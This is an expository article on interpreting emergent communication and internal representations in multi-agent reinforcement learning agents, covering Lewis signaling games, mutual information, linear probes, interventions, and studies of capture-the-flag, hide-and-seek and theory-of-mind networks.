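# Interpreting what multi-agent and communicating AI agents represent

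## How agents learn to signal, and the tools used to read them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent is usually a neural network that takes in observations, outputs actions, and learns only from a numerical reward. If the task requires coordination and the designers provide a channel for passing symbols, the agents often develop a code. Researchers use the term emergent communication for signaling that agents invent during training, without being given a language, because it helps them earn reward. The symbols have no given definitions and the numbers inside each network are unlabeled, so researchers have to infer what the agents represent. They can use several methods, which do not all support the same conclusions.

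Communication is useful only when agents know different things. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024) describes one kind of task in which an agent sees the whole of a small two-dimensional world and must direct a second agent, which sees only part of its surroundings, to a goal. The state is the full description of the world at a given moment, and an agent's observation is the part that reaches it. An agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into action probabilities. The agents play many games, and after each batch a learning algorithm adjusts their weights so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. Some training schemes let agents share anything while they learn, even the error signals that update their weights. At test time, each agent acts on its own history of observations and actions, as *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery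 for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) specifies for its own agents. Any information an agent then has about the hidden part of the world must come from that history, including messages, or from regularities stored in its weights during training.

### Lewis's signaling game

The basic model of signaling is much older than neural agents. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis took up an old puzzle about language. Words seem to get their meaning by agreement, yet people would need a language to reach that agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's joke about "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" who meet and agree to call a cow a cow. Lewis wanted an account that didn't require such a meeting. He started with simple cases, including Paul Revere's lantern code (one if by land, two if by sea), as Planer and Godfrey-Smith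 recall in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (2020).

The smallest version of his game has two states, two signals and two acts. Chance picks state s0 or s1 with equal probability. The sender sees the state and sends m0 or m1. The receiver sees the signal, but not the state, and chooses a0 or a1. Both players earn 1 if the act matches the state (a0 in s0, a1 in s1) and 0 otherwise. Each player has four fixed rules to choose from, which makes sixteen combinations, and the average payoff of each is easy to work out:

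| Sender's rule | a0 on m0, a1 on m1 | a1 on m0, a0 on m1 | always a0 | always a1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m0 in s0, m1 in s1 | **1** | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| m1 in s0, m0 in s1 | 0 | **1** | ½ | ½ |
| always m0 | ½ | ½ | **½** | **½** |
| always m1 | ½ | ½ | **½** | **½** |

Bold entries are the equilibria, the combinations in which neither player could do better by changing its own rule alone. Lewis called the two with a payoff of 1 signaling systems. The other four are pooling equilibria, in which the sender sends the same signal in every state and the receiver takes the same action whatever the signal. Both players do no better than chance, and the sender can't improve on this by varying a signal the receiver ignores, nor can the receiver by attending to a signal that never varies. Games with three or more states also have partial pooling equilibria, in which, for instance, one signal covers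 two of the states and the receiver has to guess between them.

Swapping m0 and m1 in both the sender's and the receiver's rules turns one signaling system into the other and leaves every payoff the same, so nothing about the game or the signals favors either system. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) summarizes Lewis's result as showing that it is rational for both agents to stick to the convention even though it is arbitrary. Driving on the right is a standard example of such a convention. Because the choice of signal is arbitrary, studying m0 by itself cannot reveal what it means. Its meaning lies in the pair of rules, so one has to observe what prompts the signal and what follows from it.

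Simple learning is enough for players to develop signals, although Lewis assumed rational players who know the game and know that the other knows it. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes the standard model with urns. The sender has one urn for each state, holding balls marked m0 and m1, and the receiver has one urn for each signal, holding balls marked a0 and a1. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. The players draw at random and, after a success, each adds a ball of the kind just drawn to the urn it came from. If the first success comes in state s0 with signal m0 and act a0, the probability of m0 in s0 and the probability of a0 on m0 both rise from 1/2 to 2/3. This makes the same combination more likely next time, so early luck can tip the pair toward one signaling system.

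Whether agents learn a useful code depends on the game. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, tested four learning algorithms, including the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimization), on small signaling games more general than Lewis's. In these games, the players' interests may differ and sending a signal may lower the sender's payoff. All four algorithms reliably reached the equilibrium when it was unique and strict, meaning that any player who deviated would do worse. PPO did not settle when the only equilibrium was mixed. Pooling, in which the sender's signals reveal nothing, is never strict in Lewis's game. If the receiver ignores the signals, the sender loses nothing by varying them, so learners can drift away from pooling. In some of the more general games pooling is strict, and there all four algorithms converged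 on it. Stable behavior after training therefore doesn't show that the messages carry information.

### Neural senders and receivers

Lewis's game is still by far the most common task in the field, according to *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026), a survey of roughly ten years of work. The players are now neural networks that start from random weights. The sender converts its input, such as a photograph or a list of attributes like color and shape, into an internal vector of numbers, and a second component turns that vector into a message of one or more symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver converts the message into another vector and uses it to choose an action. A symbol is only an index, such as number 17 out of 1,024. When a message has several symbols, researchers can also ask whether its parts carry separate pieces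 of the meaning, a property called compositionality. The protocol is the mapping from what the sender observes to messages, and from messages to what the receiver does. Nobody writes it down, and it exists only in the networks' weights. Bailey and colleagues report that most of the interesting recent results came from small models, with fewer than 6 million parameters.

Sending a message in these games usually carries no penalty. Economists call such communication cheap talk, and *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) adds that it does not commit the sender to anything and is not guaranteed to be true. These properties do no harm when the agents share one reward. When their interests diverge, a sender may benefit from misleading the receiver, which gives the receiver reason to ignore its messages.

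Most experiments use one of three kinds of task. In a referential game, the receiver uses the sender's message to pick out the target the sender saw. An influential early example showed both agents two photographs, drawn from about 500 categories of object, and let the sender use a single symbol to identify one of them. The number of wrong candidates, called distractors, varies between experiments from none to thousands. In a reconstruction game, the receiver gets no candidates and must reproduce the sender's whole input from the message. This difference matters when interpreting the messages, because a reconstruction message has to describe the whole input, while a referential message can leave out most of it and still separate the target from the distractors.

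Situated tasks place agents in a simulated space where they move around and pursue a goal that communication may help them reach. These tasks are more lifelike than referential games but harder to interpret. In a referential game, a receiver with no other hint about the target can beat chance only by using the message, so beating chance proves communication. Agents in a situated task may succeed without using the channel, or they may communicate in other ways. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that began pointing, guiding and pushing one another when their channel was removed.

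Discrete symbols also make training hard. Because the sender must pick a single symbol, the receiver's error cannot flow back through the message to adjust the sender's weights. One remedy, the REINFORCE algorithm, samples a symbol and makes it more probable if the reward beats the recent average and less probable if it falls short. Another, Gumbel-Softmax, replaces the choice during training with a noisy blend of symbols that error signals can pass through. A "temperature" setting controls how close the blend comes to a single symbol.

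Neither remedy is dependable. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019), Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues trained agents to communicate numbers. More than half of the Gumbel-Softmax runs succeeded, as did about a fifth of the REINFORCE runs. They analyzed only the successful runs, so their findings apply only to codes that worked. Rita and colleagues have a different reservation about Gumbel-Softmax, which is that it gives the sender the receiver's exact error, as if the two were mentally connected.

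### Counting bits

Lewis wrote about coordination and hardly mentioned information. Zubek and colleagues found that "coordination" appears 138 times in *Convention* and "information" 11 times. In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms combined Lewis's game with Claude Shannon's theory of communication. "Coordination" appears 7 times in that book and "information" 358 times. Combining the two gave the field its standard way of measuring a code.

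Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. Two equally likely states have an entropy of 1 bit, and a state known for certain has an entropy of 0. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For states S and messages M it is

I(S; M) = Σ p(s, m) log₂ [ p(s | m) / p(s) ],

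summed over all pairs, and it is zero if the two are independent.

In the two-state game, seeing m0 in a signaling system raises the probability of s0 from 1/2 to 1. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1. The same holds for m1, so the messages carry 1 bit, which is all the information there is about the state. Under pooling, the probability stays at 1/2, the ratio is 1, and the messages carry 0 bits. If the sender follows a signaling system but sends the wrong signal one time in ten, a receiver who sees m0 can be only 90 percent sure of s0. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the messages carry 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and nearly half the information is lost.

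The figure measures how much information the signals carry, but not their content. Both signaling systems score exactly 1 bit, although m0 means opposite things in them. Recovering the content requires looking at the individual terms, the ratio for each state given each message, as Freeborn does. Freeborn also distinguishes the information a signal carries about the state, which depends on the sender, from the information it carries about the coming act, which depends on the receiver.

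### Probes and interventions

Messages at least come in countable symbols. The internal state of a network is a vector of perhaps hundreds of continuous numbers, and the usual tool for reading it is the probe, a small classifier trained on the activations to test whether a given fact can be read from them. Suppose the question is whether an agent's memory registers that a door behind it is open. The experimenter freezes the agent, records its activation vector h at thousands of moments, and labels each one y = 1 (open) or y = 0 (shut). A linear probe then fits weights w and an offset b so that

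p(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

matches the labels, and the experimenter checks its accuracy on games it was not fitted to. The score needs a baseline. If the door is open 90 percent of the time, 90 percent accuracy is worth nothing. Simplicity is deliberate here, since a large classifier could compute the fact from raw ingredients in h, and its success would then reflect its own work more than the agent's. The price is that a linear probe can miss a fact that the network encodes in some more tangled form.

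Probes and mutual information scores measure correlation. They can show that a message or an internal state contains information, but not that anything downstream uses it. Testing for use requires an intervention, in which researchers change the message or the activation, hold everything else fixed, and observe what changes in the agent's behavior.

In Kharitonov and colleagues' Guess Number game, the sender sees an 8-bit number, from 0 to 255, and sends one symbol. The receiver already knows some of the bits and must output all eight. When the receiver lacked at least one bit, the successful agents' messages carried little more information than the missing bits, even though the sender saw the full number in every version of the game. When the receiver already had the entire number, the messages carried considerably more than the roughly 0 bits this pattern would predict, so they would qualify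 as communication if judged by mutual information alone.

The researchers then shuffled the messages, so that the receiver got its own correct input with a message meant for some other number. Accuracy barely changed, because the receiver had been ignoring the messages. Since no reward depended on the messages, the sender was under no pressure to simplify its code. Signaling is called positive when messages depend on what the sender observes or does, and listening is called positive when messages affect the receiver's behavior. These agents showed positive signaling but almost no positive listening. *Emergent Communication* (2022) finds the same division in the training loss. Under mild assumptions, the agents' loss in a Lewis game splits into a term for how much the messages reveal about the state and a term for how well the two agents' interpretations match.

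The same doubt applies to internal states. A network with memory may retain a fact only because it was in the input, and a probe will detect it whether or not the policy uses it. To test whether the policy does, researchers can shift the activations along the probe's direction w and check whether the action probabilities change. This test can also mislead, because the edit may produce an internal state that never occurs in play, and the agent may then behave strangely only because the state is unfamiliar. Shuffling real messages carries less of this risk. In the Guess Number test, every message was one the sender actually uses, at its usual frequency, and only the pairing with the receiver's input was new.

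## What capture-the-flag and hide-and-seek agents know about the game

Probes need labeled examples, and a video game can supply millions of them because its engine keeps an exact record of every player and object. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) used this record to find out what DeepMind's agents had learned about capture the flag, which they played in a modified version of the first-person shooter Quake III Arena.

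Each team has a base with a flag in it. To score, a player touches the other team's flag, carries it home and touches their own team's flag, which must be at its base. Tagging an opponent makes them drop any flag they are carrying and sends them back to their base after a delay. A dropped flag is stray while it is away from its base. Its own team can return it by touching it, and the other team can pick it up again. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

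The capture-the-flag agents trained in two-against-two games on randomly generated maps. Each agent received an 84-by-84-pixel image of the scene in front of it 15 times a second, along with its own last action and reward, and then chose its next action. The agents had no message channel, so they could learn about their teammates during a game only from the image or the reward. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents in parallel for about 450,000 games, drawing each agent's partners and opponents from the same population. They called the trained agents FTW ("For The Win"). In a tournament with 40 human players, on maps new to both sides, the FTW agents won more often than the humans. The researchers suspected that agents this skilled had learned a rich representation of the game.

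### Knowledge as decodability

FTW's memory consists mainly of two recurrent networks, each of which carries a vector of numbers from one moment to the next. One network updates at every step and the other more slowly. The two vectors joined together form the internal state h. Jaderberg and colleagues say the agent knows a fact if a linear probe, in this case logistic regression on h, predicts that fact accurately. The paper sets no cutoff for accuracy, so knowledge in this sense is a matter of degree.

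The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?", and asked each at five time offsets, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 features. They fitted a probe for each feature on 4.5 million game situations, as many as a single player meets in 1,000 full games. They held out whole games for testing. Two moments a fifteenth of a second apart are almost identical, so a random split would have put near-copies of the training examples into the test set.

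The time offsets are short, since 20 frames at 15 steps a second come to 1.3 seconds at most. A flag's status will often stay the same for that long, so a probe can make many correct predictions about the near future using only information about the present.

The definition is also easy to meet. If an icon in the corner of the screen changed color when someone took the flag, logistic regression on the raw pixels could easily detect the change, and the image itself would count as knowing where the flag is. As a partial safeguard, described in the supplement, the researchers probed an untrained copy of the FTW network with random weights for the same features. A random network's internal state still carries information from the current image, so anything a probe decodes from it comes from the input and the architecture. Any improvement over that level must come from training, and the share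 of the 200 features that probes could decode did rise as FTW trained. But some of that improvement could come from learning to read an icon, so this control cannot show whether the agent reads a feature off the screen or works it out.

### What the probes found

The probe results are AUCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen moment when the fact is true higher than a randomly chosen moment when it is false. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect separation gives 100. For example, if three true moments score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the true moment scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 83 percent. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on how common the fact is.

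For the feature "both flags are stray," the probe scored 91 percent on the FTW agent and 70 percent on a baseline agent trained by self-play, which played only with and against copies of itself. Jaderberg and colleagues cite this as an example of how well FTW encodes features related to the past.

A probe that scores 91 percent can still be unreliable about any particular moment. A probe that catches 83 percent of the true cases and raises a false alarm in 17 percent of the others would score about that much. If both flags were stray for 2 percent of the game (an invented figure), only about one in eleven of its alarms would be right. The score also doesn't show that the agent combines the two facts. If one direction in h encodes whether the home flag is stray and another encodes the same for the opponents' flag, a linear probe can add the two and set its threshold so that only both together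 exceed it. The probe would then detect the conjunction even though the agent might not represent it.

The 21-point gap between the agents has several possible causes. FTW had a slow memory and a varied population to play with, and the baseline had neither. The supplement shows another difference, which the paper does not discuss. Both agents learned from points for 13 kinds of event, but the baseline used Quake's standard values, which are zero for seven of them, including a teammate picking up the flag and everything the opponents do with a flag. FTW's rewards started out nonzero for all 13, and its most recent reward was one of its inputs. Each time an opponent took the flag, even out of sight, FTW received a small negative number that the baseline never got. Some of FTW's extra knowledge may have come from this signal.

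As the FTW agent trained, probes could first decode facts about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Knowledge about tagging and the teammate's situation came later than the flag knowledge, which was immediately useful. This order fits the rewards, since early in training the agents put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag.

As Jaderberg and colleagues stress, no agent was ever trained on the 200 features, but two parts of the training would push a network toward representing flags. Most of the 13 rewarded events concern flags, and every agent also practiced predicting reward from three consecutive images. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the concepts as emerging spontaneously, purely through reinforcement learning, which understates this influence.

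### Clusters and single neurons

The probes test one fact at a time. To see the internal states as a whole, the researchers used t-SNE, which places vectors of hundreds of numbers on a flat plot so that near neighbors stay close together. It does not preserve larger distances, so the size of a cluster and the gaps between clusters mean little. Each dot was one moment of play, colored by the game situation. Dots of the same color clustered together, according to combinations of flag status, the kind of room the agent was in, and whether it was waiting to re-enter the game after a tag. In *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's own account of the version published in *Science*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) take the clusters as a sign that the agent represents similar game states similarly.

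Room colors are a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. On the indoor maps, the red team's base is red, the blue team's base is blue, other rooms are gray and corridors are yellow. Two moments in the same kind of room produce similar images, so even a network that only passed its input along would group them by room. The flag clusters are harder to explain this way. The self-play agent's plot was much less orderly, especially for flag possession.

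Some facts could be read from a single neuron. The researchers recorded 100 games against scripted bots and, for each fact, searched for the one neuron whose activation best separated true from false with a single threshold. If this rule was right in more than 97 percent of the 450,000 steps, they called the neuron distinctly selective. FTW had four such neurons and the self-play agent had two. The paper describes one of FTW's as active "if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag." After 45,000 training games this information was spread over many neurons, and by about 200,000 games a single neuron carried it.

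The 97 percent accuracy threshold is hard to judge without knowing how often the teammate has the flag. The paper's plots of how the selective neurons respond in different situations are better evidence, because they show the activations themselves. Because the search finds only the best neuron, it can show that one neuron became sufficient for reading the fact, but not that the others stopped carrying it. Fitting a new probe without that neuron would have shown whether they did.

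### Reading the screen or modeling the teammate

A neuron that tracks what a teammate is doing sounds like the beginning of a model of another player. The supplement mentions, however, that every player can see their "team, shield, and flag status on screen." For each of the facts that the paper singles out, there is a way to get the answer without representing anything about the teammate beyond what the agent sees:

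| Fact | A simpler source for it |
|---|---|
| I have the flag | The display, or the reward for picking the flag up |
| Both flags are stray | The display |
| My teammate has the flag | The display and the fact that I don't have it |
| I saw my teammate recently | Memory of my own view |
| I will soon be in the opponents' base | My own position and direction |

An agent can infer the third row by elimination. In a game of two against two, only two players can carry the opponents' flag. If the display distinguishes a carried flag from one that is at its base or on the ground, an agent that isn't carrying the flag can conclude that its teammate is. The reward also helps, since FTW received one whenever its teammate picked up the flag, but it would not be enough alone, because none of the 13 events marks when an opponent tags the teammate and the flag drops.

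The best evidence that these neurons do more than copy an icon comes from a saliency analysis, which measures how strongly a small change in each pixel would change a neuron's activation. Jaderberg and colleagues show one example, for a neuron that encodes whether an opponent is holding a flag. At first the neuron was most sensitive to the opponent carrying the flag. Two steps later it was sensitive to both opponents. Two steps after that, when the carrier had been tagged and the flag had returned to its base, it was sensitive to the information on the display. The neuron seems to use whichever part of the image is relevant, so it is reasonable to describe it as tracking a fact about the game. However, this example covers only one situation, and the fact was visible throughout.

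A feature that required a model of the teammate would concern something the agent cannot see, such as where an out-of-sight teammate is heading. Jaderberg and colleagues don't highlight any such feature in their results. Their evidence supports the claim that FTW keeps track of the game, including its teammate's part in it, but doesn't establish whether FTW represents the teammate as another player with its own situation.

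### Whether the agent uses what it encodes

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports an intervention on the neurons. The obvious experiment would be to hold the teammate neuron at its "teammate has the flag" value when the teammate doesn't have it, and see whether the agent escorts the teammate or defends the base. If the agent's behavior stayed the same, the result would be hard to interpret, since other neurons might carry the same information. A less invasive test would be to cover the flag display for a few seconds and see whether the neuron keeps its value when the agent has to rely on memory.

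The researchers did intervene on the agents' accuracy and reaction time. They made the agents miss more tags, until their accuracy was close to the human level, and the agents were still more likely to win. For the 2019 version, they trained agents that saw everything with a delay of 267 milliseconds, similar to human reaction times. Jaderberg and colleagues report that strong human players won only 21 percent of the time against these agents. These experiments are evidence that the agents didn't win on reflexes alone, which makes it more plausible that they rely on knowledge of the game, but the experiments don't show which of the decoded facts the agents use.

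An analysis of FTW's external memory, a separate store of vectors that the network can write to and read back, gives somewhat better evidence of what the agent uses. Whatever the network reads from this store feeds into its later computation, whereas it may not use information that a probe can extract. Early in a game on a new map, the agent mostly read memories of its own recent path. Once it had found the entrances to both bases, it mostly read memories it had written at those entrances. Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that these memories help with navigation, but they do not test this by erasing them.

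The agents' behavior gives indirect evidence about whether they represent their teammate. The researchers cut the games into two-second pieces and automatically sorted them into 32 types of behavior. One type, following a teammate, became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. An agent that follows its teammate must be responding to where the teammate is, at least while the teammate is in view. In a cooperative variant without opponents, pairs of FTW agents scored 37 flags per match on average, against 9 for pairs of self-play agents. Better teamwork could explain the difference, but so could better navigation by agents that ignored each other.

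### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

Strategy seems to require knowledge of an opponent even more than teamwork requires knowledge of a partner. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. One to three hiders face one to three seekers. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The seekers cannot move for the first 40 percent of the game. After that, the hiders earn 1 at every step if all of them are hidden and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite reward. Agents receive no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

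Each of these agents receives the positions and velocities of the objects and players in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it, along with distance readings from sensors around its body. It receives no images. The input doesn't include opponents behind walls, so an agent would need memory to keep track of them.

At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to push boxes together into shelters and lock them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. The hiders needed only about 10 million more to learn to take the ramps to the edge of the play area before the seekers could move, and lock them there. By 380 million games, the seekers had found that they could bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and "surf" it to the shelter, because the simulation let agents push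 themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end before this, when the hiders learned to lock the ramps. The hiders responded to the surfing by locking all the boxes they could before building.

Hiders could learn to lock the ramps without foreseeing what the seekers will do with them. Over millions of games, hiders that left the ramps unlocked received less reward, and reinforcement learning makes actions that precede low reward less probable. The result could be a fixed routine (ramps first, then boxes) in which nothing represents a seeker. The agent would then carry out the routine even against seekers that had never learned to use a ramp.

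Teams of two and three hiders locked 25 and 36 percent more boxes during the preparation phase than a single hider did, and Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that larger teams divide the labor. But two hiders who ignored each other could also lock more boxes than one. It is more suggestive of cooperation that the hiders each bring a separate box to the building site, since this requires them not to reach for the same one.

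### One readout from a frozen memory

Baker and colleagues designed five tests of particular abilities because they did not want to judge their agents on impressions of this kind. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents trained from scratch and with agents that had practiced count-based exploration, which gives larger rewards for situations the agent has rarely reached.

| Test | Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
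|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Report how many of six boxes went left, after walls have hidden them | Slightly worse than count-based agents |
| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
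| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as training from scratch, reached a little more slowly |

The agents kept learning during four of these tests, so their scores reflect both what they had learned in hide-and-seek and how readily their networks adapted to a new task. This makes the scores weak evidence about what the networks encoded when the tests began.

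Object Counting is the exception. The agent is fixed in place and watches six boxes move at random to the left or right until they disappear behind walls. Baker and colleagues froze the agent's network and trained only a small classifier on its memory state to predict how many boxes went left, from zero to six. This is a probe, though its layer of 64 units makes it somewhat more powerful than the linear probes used on FTW. If each box is equally likely to go either way, always answering "three" is right 31 percent of the time, so the classifier's accuracy should be compared with that figure. The researchers meant the test to measure object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the count-based ones, even though hiding and seeking would seem to be good practice for this.

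Baker and colleagues believe the results were mixed because the agents' representations of skills are entangled, meaning that the network doesn't store them separately enough to adapt one without disturbing others. They conjecture that hide-and-seek training helped where the agent could reuse learned features of the scene, and failed to help where it would have had to reuse whole skills. This is a reasonable account of Shelter Construction. It does not fit Object Counting well, because the agent there is fixed in place and its network is frozen, so it has no skill to perform or adapt. The classifier needed only features, so the conjecture predicts that hide-and-seek training would give an advantage on this test.

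The researchers repeated the tests with agents saved from each of the six phases. Agents from the first phase, which could only run and chase, did extremely well at Object Counting, much better than the later agents and all the baselines. The ability then disappeared as the strategies became more sophisticated. Among the count-based agents, too, those that had become better at moving objects around counted worse. In an appendix, Baker and colleagues conjecture that counting may have little to do with skills like navigation and tool use. Training for reward does nothing to preserve a count that the network never needs, and later training may have overwritten it. Alternatively, the later agents may still have had the information in a form that the small classifier couldn't read.

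The paper did not test whether the agents model their opponents. All five tests involve a single agent, and the inputs that would describe other players are filled with zeros or missing. The six strategies show how far the agents adapted to each other over hundreds of millions of games, but not whether a hider in its shelter represents where the seekers are. Object Counting could have been extended to test this by training a classifier on the same frozen memory state to predict the position of a seeker behind a wall.

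## What counts as a model of another agent

Researchers call an agent's internal representation of another agent's situation, beliefs, goals or next action an opponent model, even when the other agent is a teammate. Good teamwork is weak evidence for such a model, because agents can coordinate through fixed habits until the task gets hard. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained teams of three pursuers to catch a fleeing evader. In one version, the pursuers could not see each other but still coordinated, because each had learned to approach from its own fixed angle. This worked when they were at least as fast as the evader, but failed when they had only 80 percent of its speed. Pursuers that could see each other still succeeded at half the evader's speed.

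### Three conditions

An agent and a partner might each control a cook in a game about making onion soup. The cooks have to put onions in the pot and fetch a plate. The question is whether the agent represents that its partner is about to fetch the plate.

The weakest condition for saying that an agent models its partner is that a fact about the partner can be decoded from the agent's activations. If a probe on those activations correctly predicts the partner's next errand in 90 percent of held-out moments, when guessing would give 50 percent, the activations contain that information in some form.

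A stronger condition is that the information is more than a by-product of what the agent sees or is about to do. If the partner is standing at the plate rack, a probe could get the answer from the observation alone. If the agent always leaves the plates to its partner when it goes for onions, the probe may be detecting the agent's own plan. Researchers can fit the same kind of probe to the raw observation and to the agent's chosen action, and check whether the probe on the activations is more accurate. A cleaner test compares pairs of moments with the same kitchen, positions and planned action but different partners, one who has fetched every plate so far and one who has never fetched any. If the probe gives the right answer for each, the agent has retained something about the partner.

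The strongest condition is that changing the representation changes behavior in the predicted way. To test this, researchers would edit the agent's activations to encode "my partner is not fetching the plate" without changing the kitchen. An agent that uses this information should then fetch the plate itself. Some other change in behavior, such as walking into the counter, would not meet the condition.

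### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also score well by memorizing labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check for this. The experimenter gives each distinct input a fixed random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. In the kitchen, this would mean tossing a coin once for each arrangement of cooks, onions and plates. Because the labels have nothing to do with the partner, the probe can learn them only by memorizing which label goes with each arrangement. If the probe scores 90 percent on the partner's errand and 85 percent on the coin tosses, most of its success may be memorization. If it scores only 55 percent on the coin tosses, the activations probably make the errand easy to read. The check works only when the same arrangements appear in training and testing, because a probe can't predict the coin toss for an arrangement it hasn't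 seen.

A comparison with an untrained network, as in the capture-the-flag study, checks instead whether training contributed to the score. An agent's own plan would pass both checks, because training creates it and a simple probe can read it. Neither check shows whether the policy uses the information. A low score is also hard to interpret, because researchers may have labeled the fact from the wrong point of view. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a board-game network that represents squares as "mine" or "theirs" rather than black or white.

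### Machine theory of mind

An early example is ToMnet, a network built solely to model other agents, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). It is named after "theory of mind", psychologists' term for the human ability to represent other people's desires, beliefs and intentions. Its input is the behavior of agents in small grid worlds. One part condenses an agent's past episodes into a vector describing its character, another condenses the current episode into a vector for its mental state, and a third uses both to predict what the agent will do next.

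In the Sally-Anne test, the best-known test of theory of mind, Sally puts an object somewhere and leaves, someone moves it, and a child who has watched everything must say where Sally will look. In the grid version, an agent sees its favorite object but has to visit another square before it can collect it. When the agent reaches that square, the objects sometimes swap places. The agent can see only a 5-by-5 window around itself. Agents were much less likely to turn back toward the old location if the swap happened inside their window, but a swap outside it did not affect their next move. ToMnet was given the whole grid, yet it predicted this pattern for agents it had not encountered before.

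ToMnet did so even when its training had included no swaps, which Rabinowitz and colleagues found the most surprising result. A less interesting explanation is that ToMnet had learned that an agent's next move depends mainly on what is nearby. That rule gives the right answer without any notion of belief, and it is consistent with ToMnet expecting distant swaps to have some effect. But a single rule about distance doesn't explain all the results. When trained on agents with different fields of view, ToMnet inferred from past behavior how far each one could see and adjusted its predictions.

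A replication in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) was less favorable. A version called ToMnet-N predicted agents' paths accurately, but about 10 percent of its training data was false-belief scenarios, and the replication attributes its success mostly to patterns in that data. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a stricter test. Researchers edit the part of the observer network that represents an agent's belief or desire, and give a simulated agent the same edited belief or desire. They then measure how often the observer predicts the goal the simulated agent pursues, compared with a baseline of shuffled goals.

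ToMnet only observes the agents it predicts and gets no reward for cooperating or competing with them. Rabinowitz and colleagues left putting it inside an acting agent to future work. Their results show that a network can learn to model others if it is trained to predict them, but not whether agents trained only for reward do the same.

### Decoding a partner's destination

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. Each agent observed its own position and velocity and the positions of the landmarks and the other agents. Its network had two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory. They then recorded 4,000 episodes and fitted linear probes to predict which landmark each agent would end up at.

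The researchers' first probes scored misleadingly well because the agents had developed favorite landmarks. In one training run, the third agent took landmark 3 in 99 percent of the successful episodes, so a probe could score almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. The researchers then replaced this agent's partners with scripted ones that each went straight to a fixed spot. The team covered all the landmarks 78 percent of the time when the scripted partners left landmark 3 free, but only 5 and 2 percent of the time when they left one of the other two free. This agent was evidently going to landmark 3 out of habit and paying little attention to its partners.

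Matiisen and colleagues then shuffled the order of the agents in every training episode, which kept them from settling into fixed roles. The shuffled agents did about as well with scripted partners as with each other. Probes on their first hidden layer predicted a partner's destination with 50 to 70 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Probes on the agents' observations did worse, and probes on their output did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that the agents had learned to make their partners' intentions explicit.

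The comparisons are the right ones, but they leave two gaps. First, if the agents always ended at different landmarks, an agent that knew only its own destination could rule that landmark out for a partner and guess correctly half the time. Scores at the low end of the 50 to 70 percent range therefore don't require a model of the partner. Comparing with the output doesn't exclude this, because the output is only the agent's current acceleration, while the hidden layer may encode its destination. Second, scores near 70 percent require more information, but the network expands 14 inputs into 128 units, and even random weights could make a fact such as "this landmark is closest to my partner" easier to read with a linear probe. Matiisen and colleagues report no probe of an untrained network, and they did not edit the hidden layer to see whether the agent would choose another landmark.

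### Forcing the value of a concept

Researchers can design a network to represent its partner, rather than searching a trained network for such a representation. Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues did this in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, where they trained agents with what they call concept bottleneck policies. The network first estimates a list of concepts that people can understand, such as a teammate's orientation, and then bases its action on those estimates. Because the network is built to encode this information, decoding it doesn't show that the agent uses it. Researchers can test whether the agent relies on an estimate by overriding it during play and measuring how much reward is lost.

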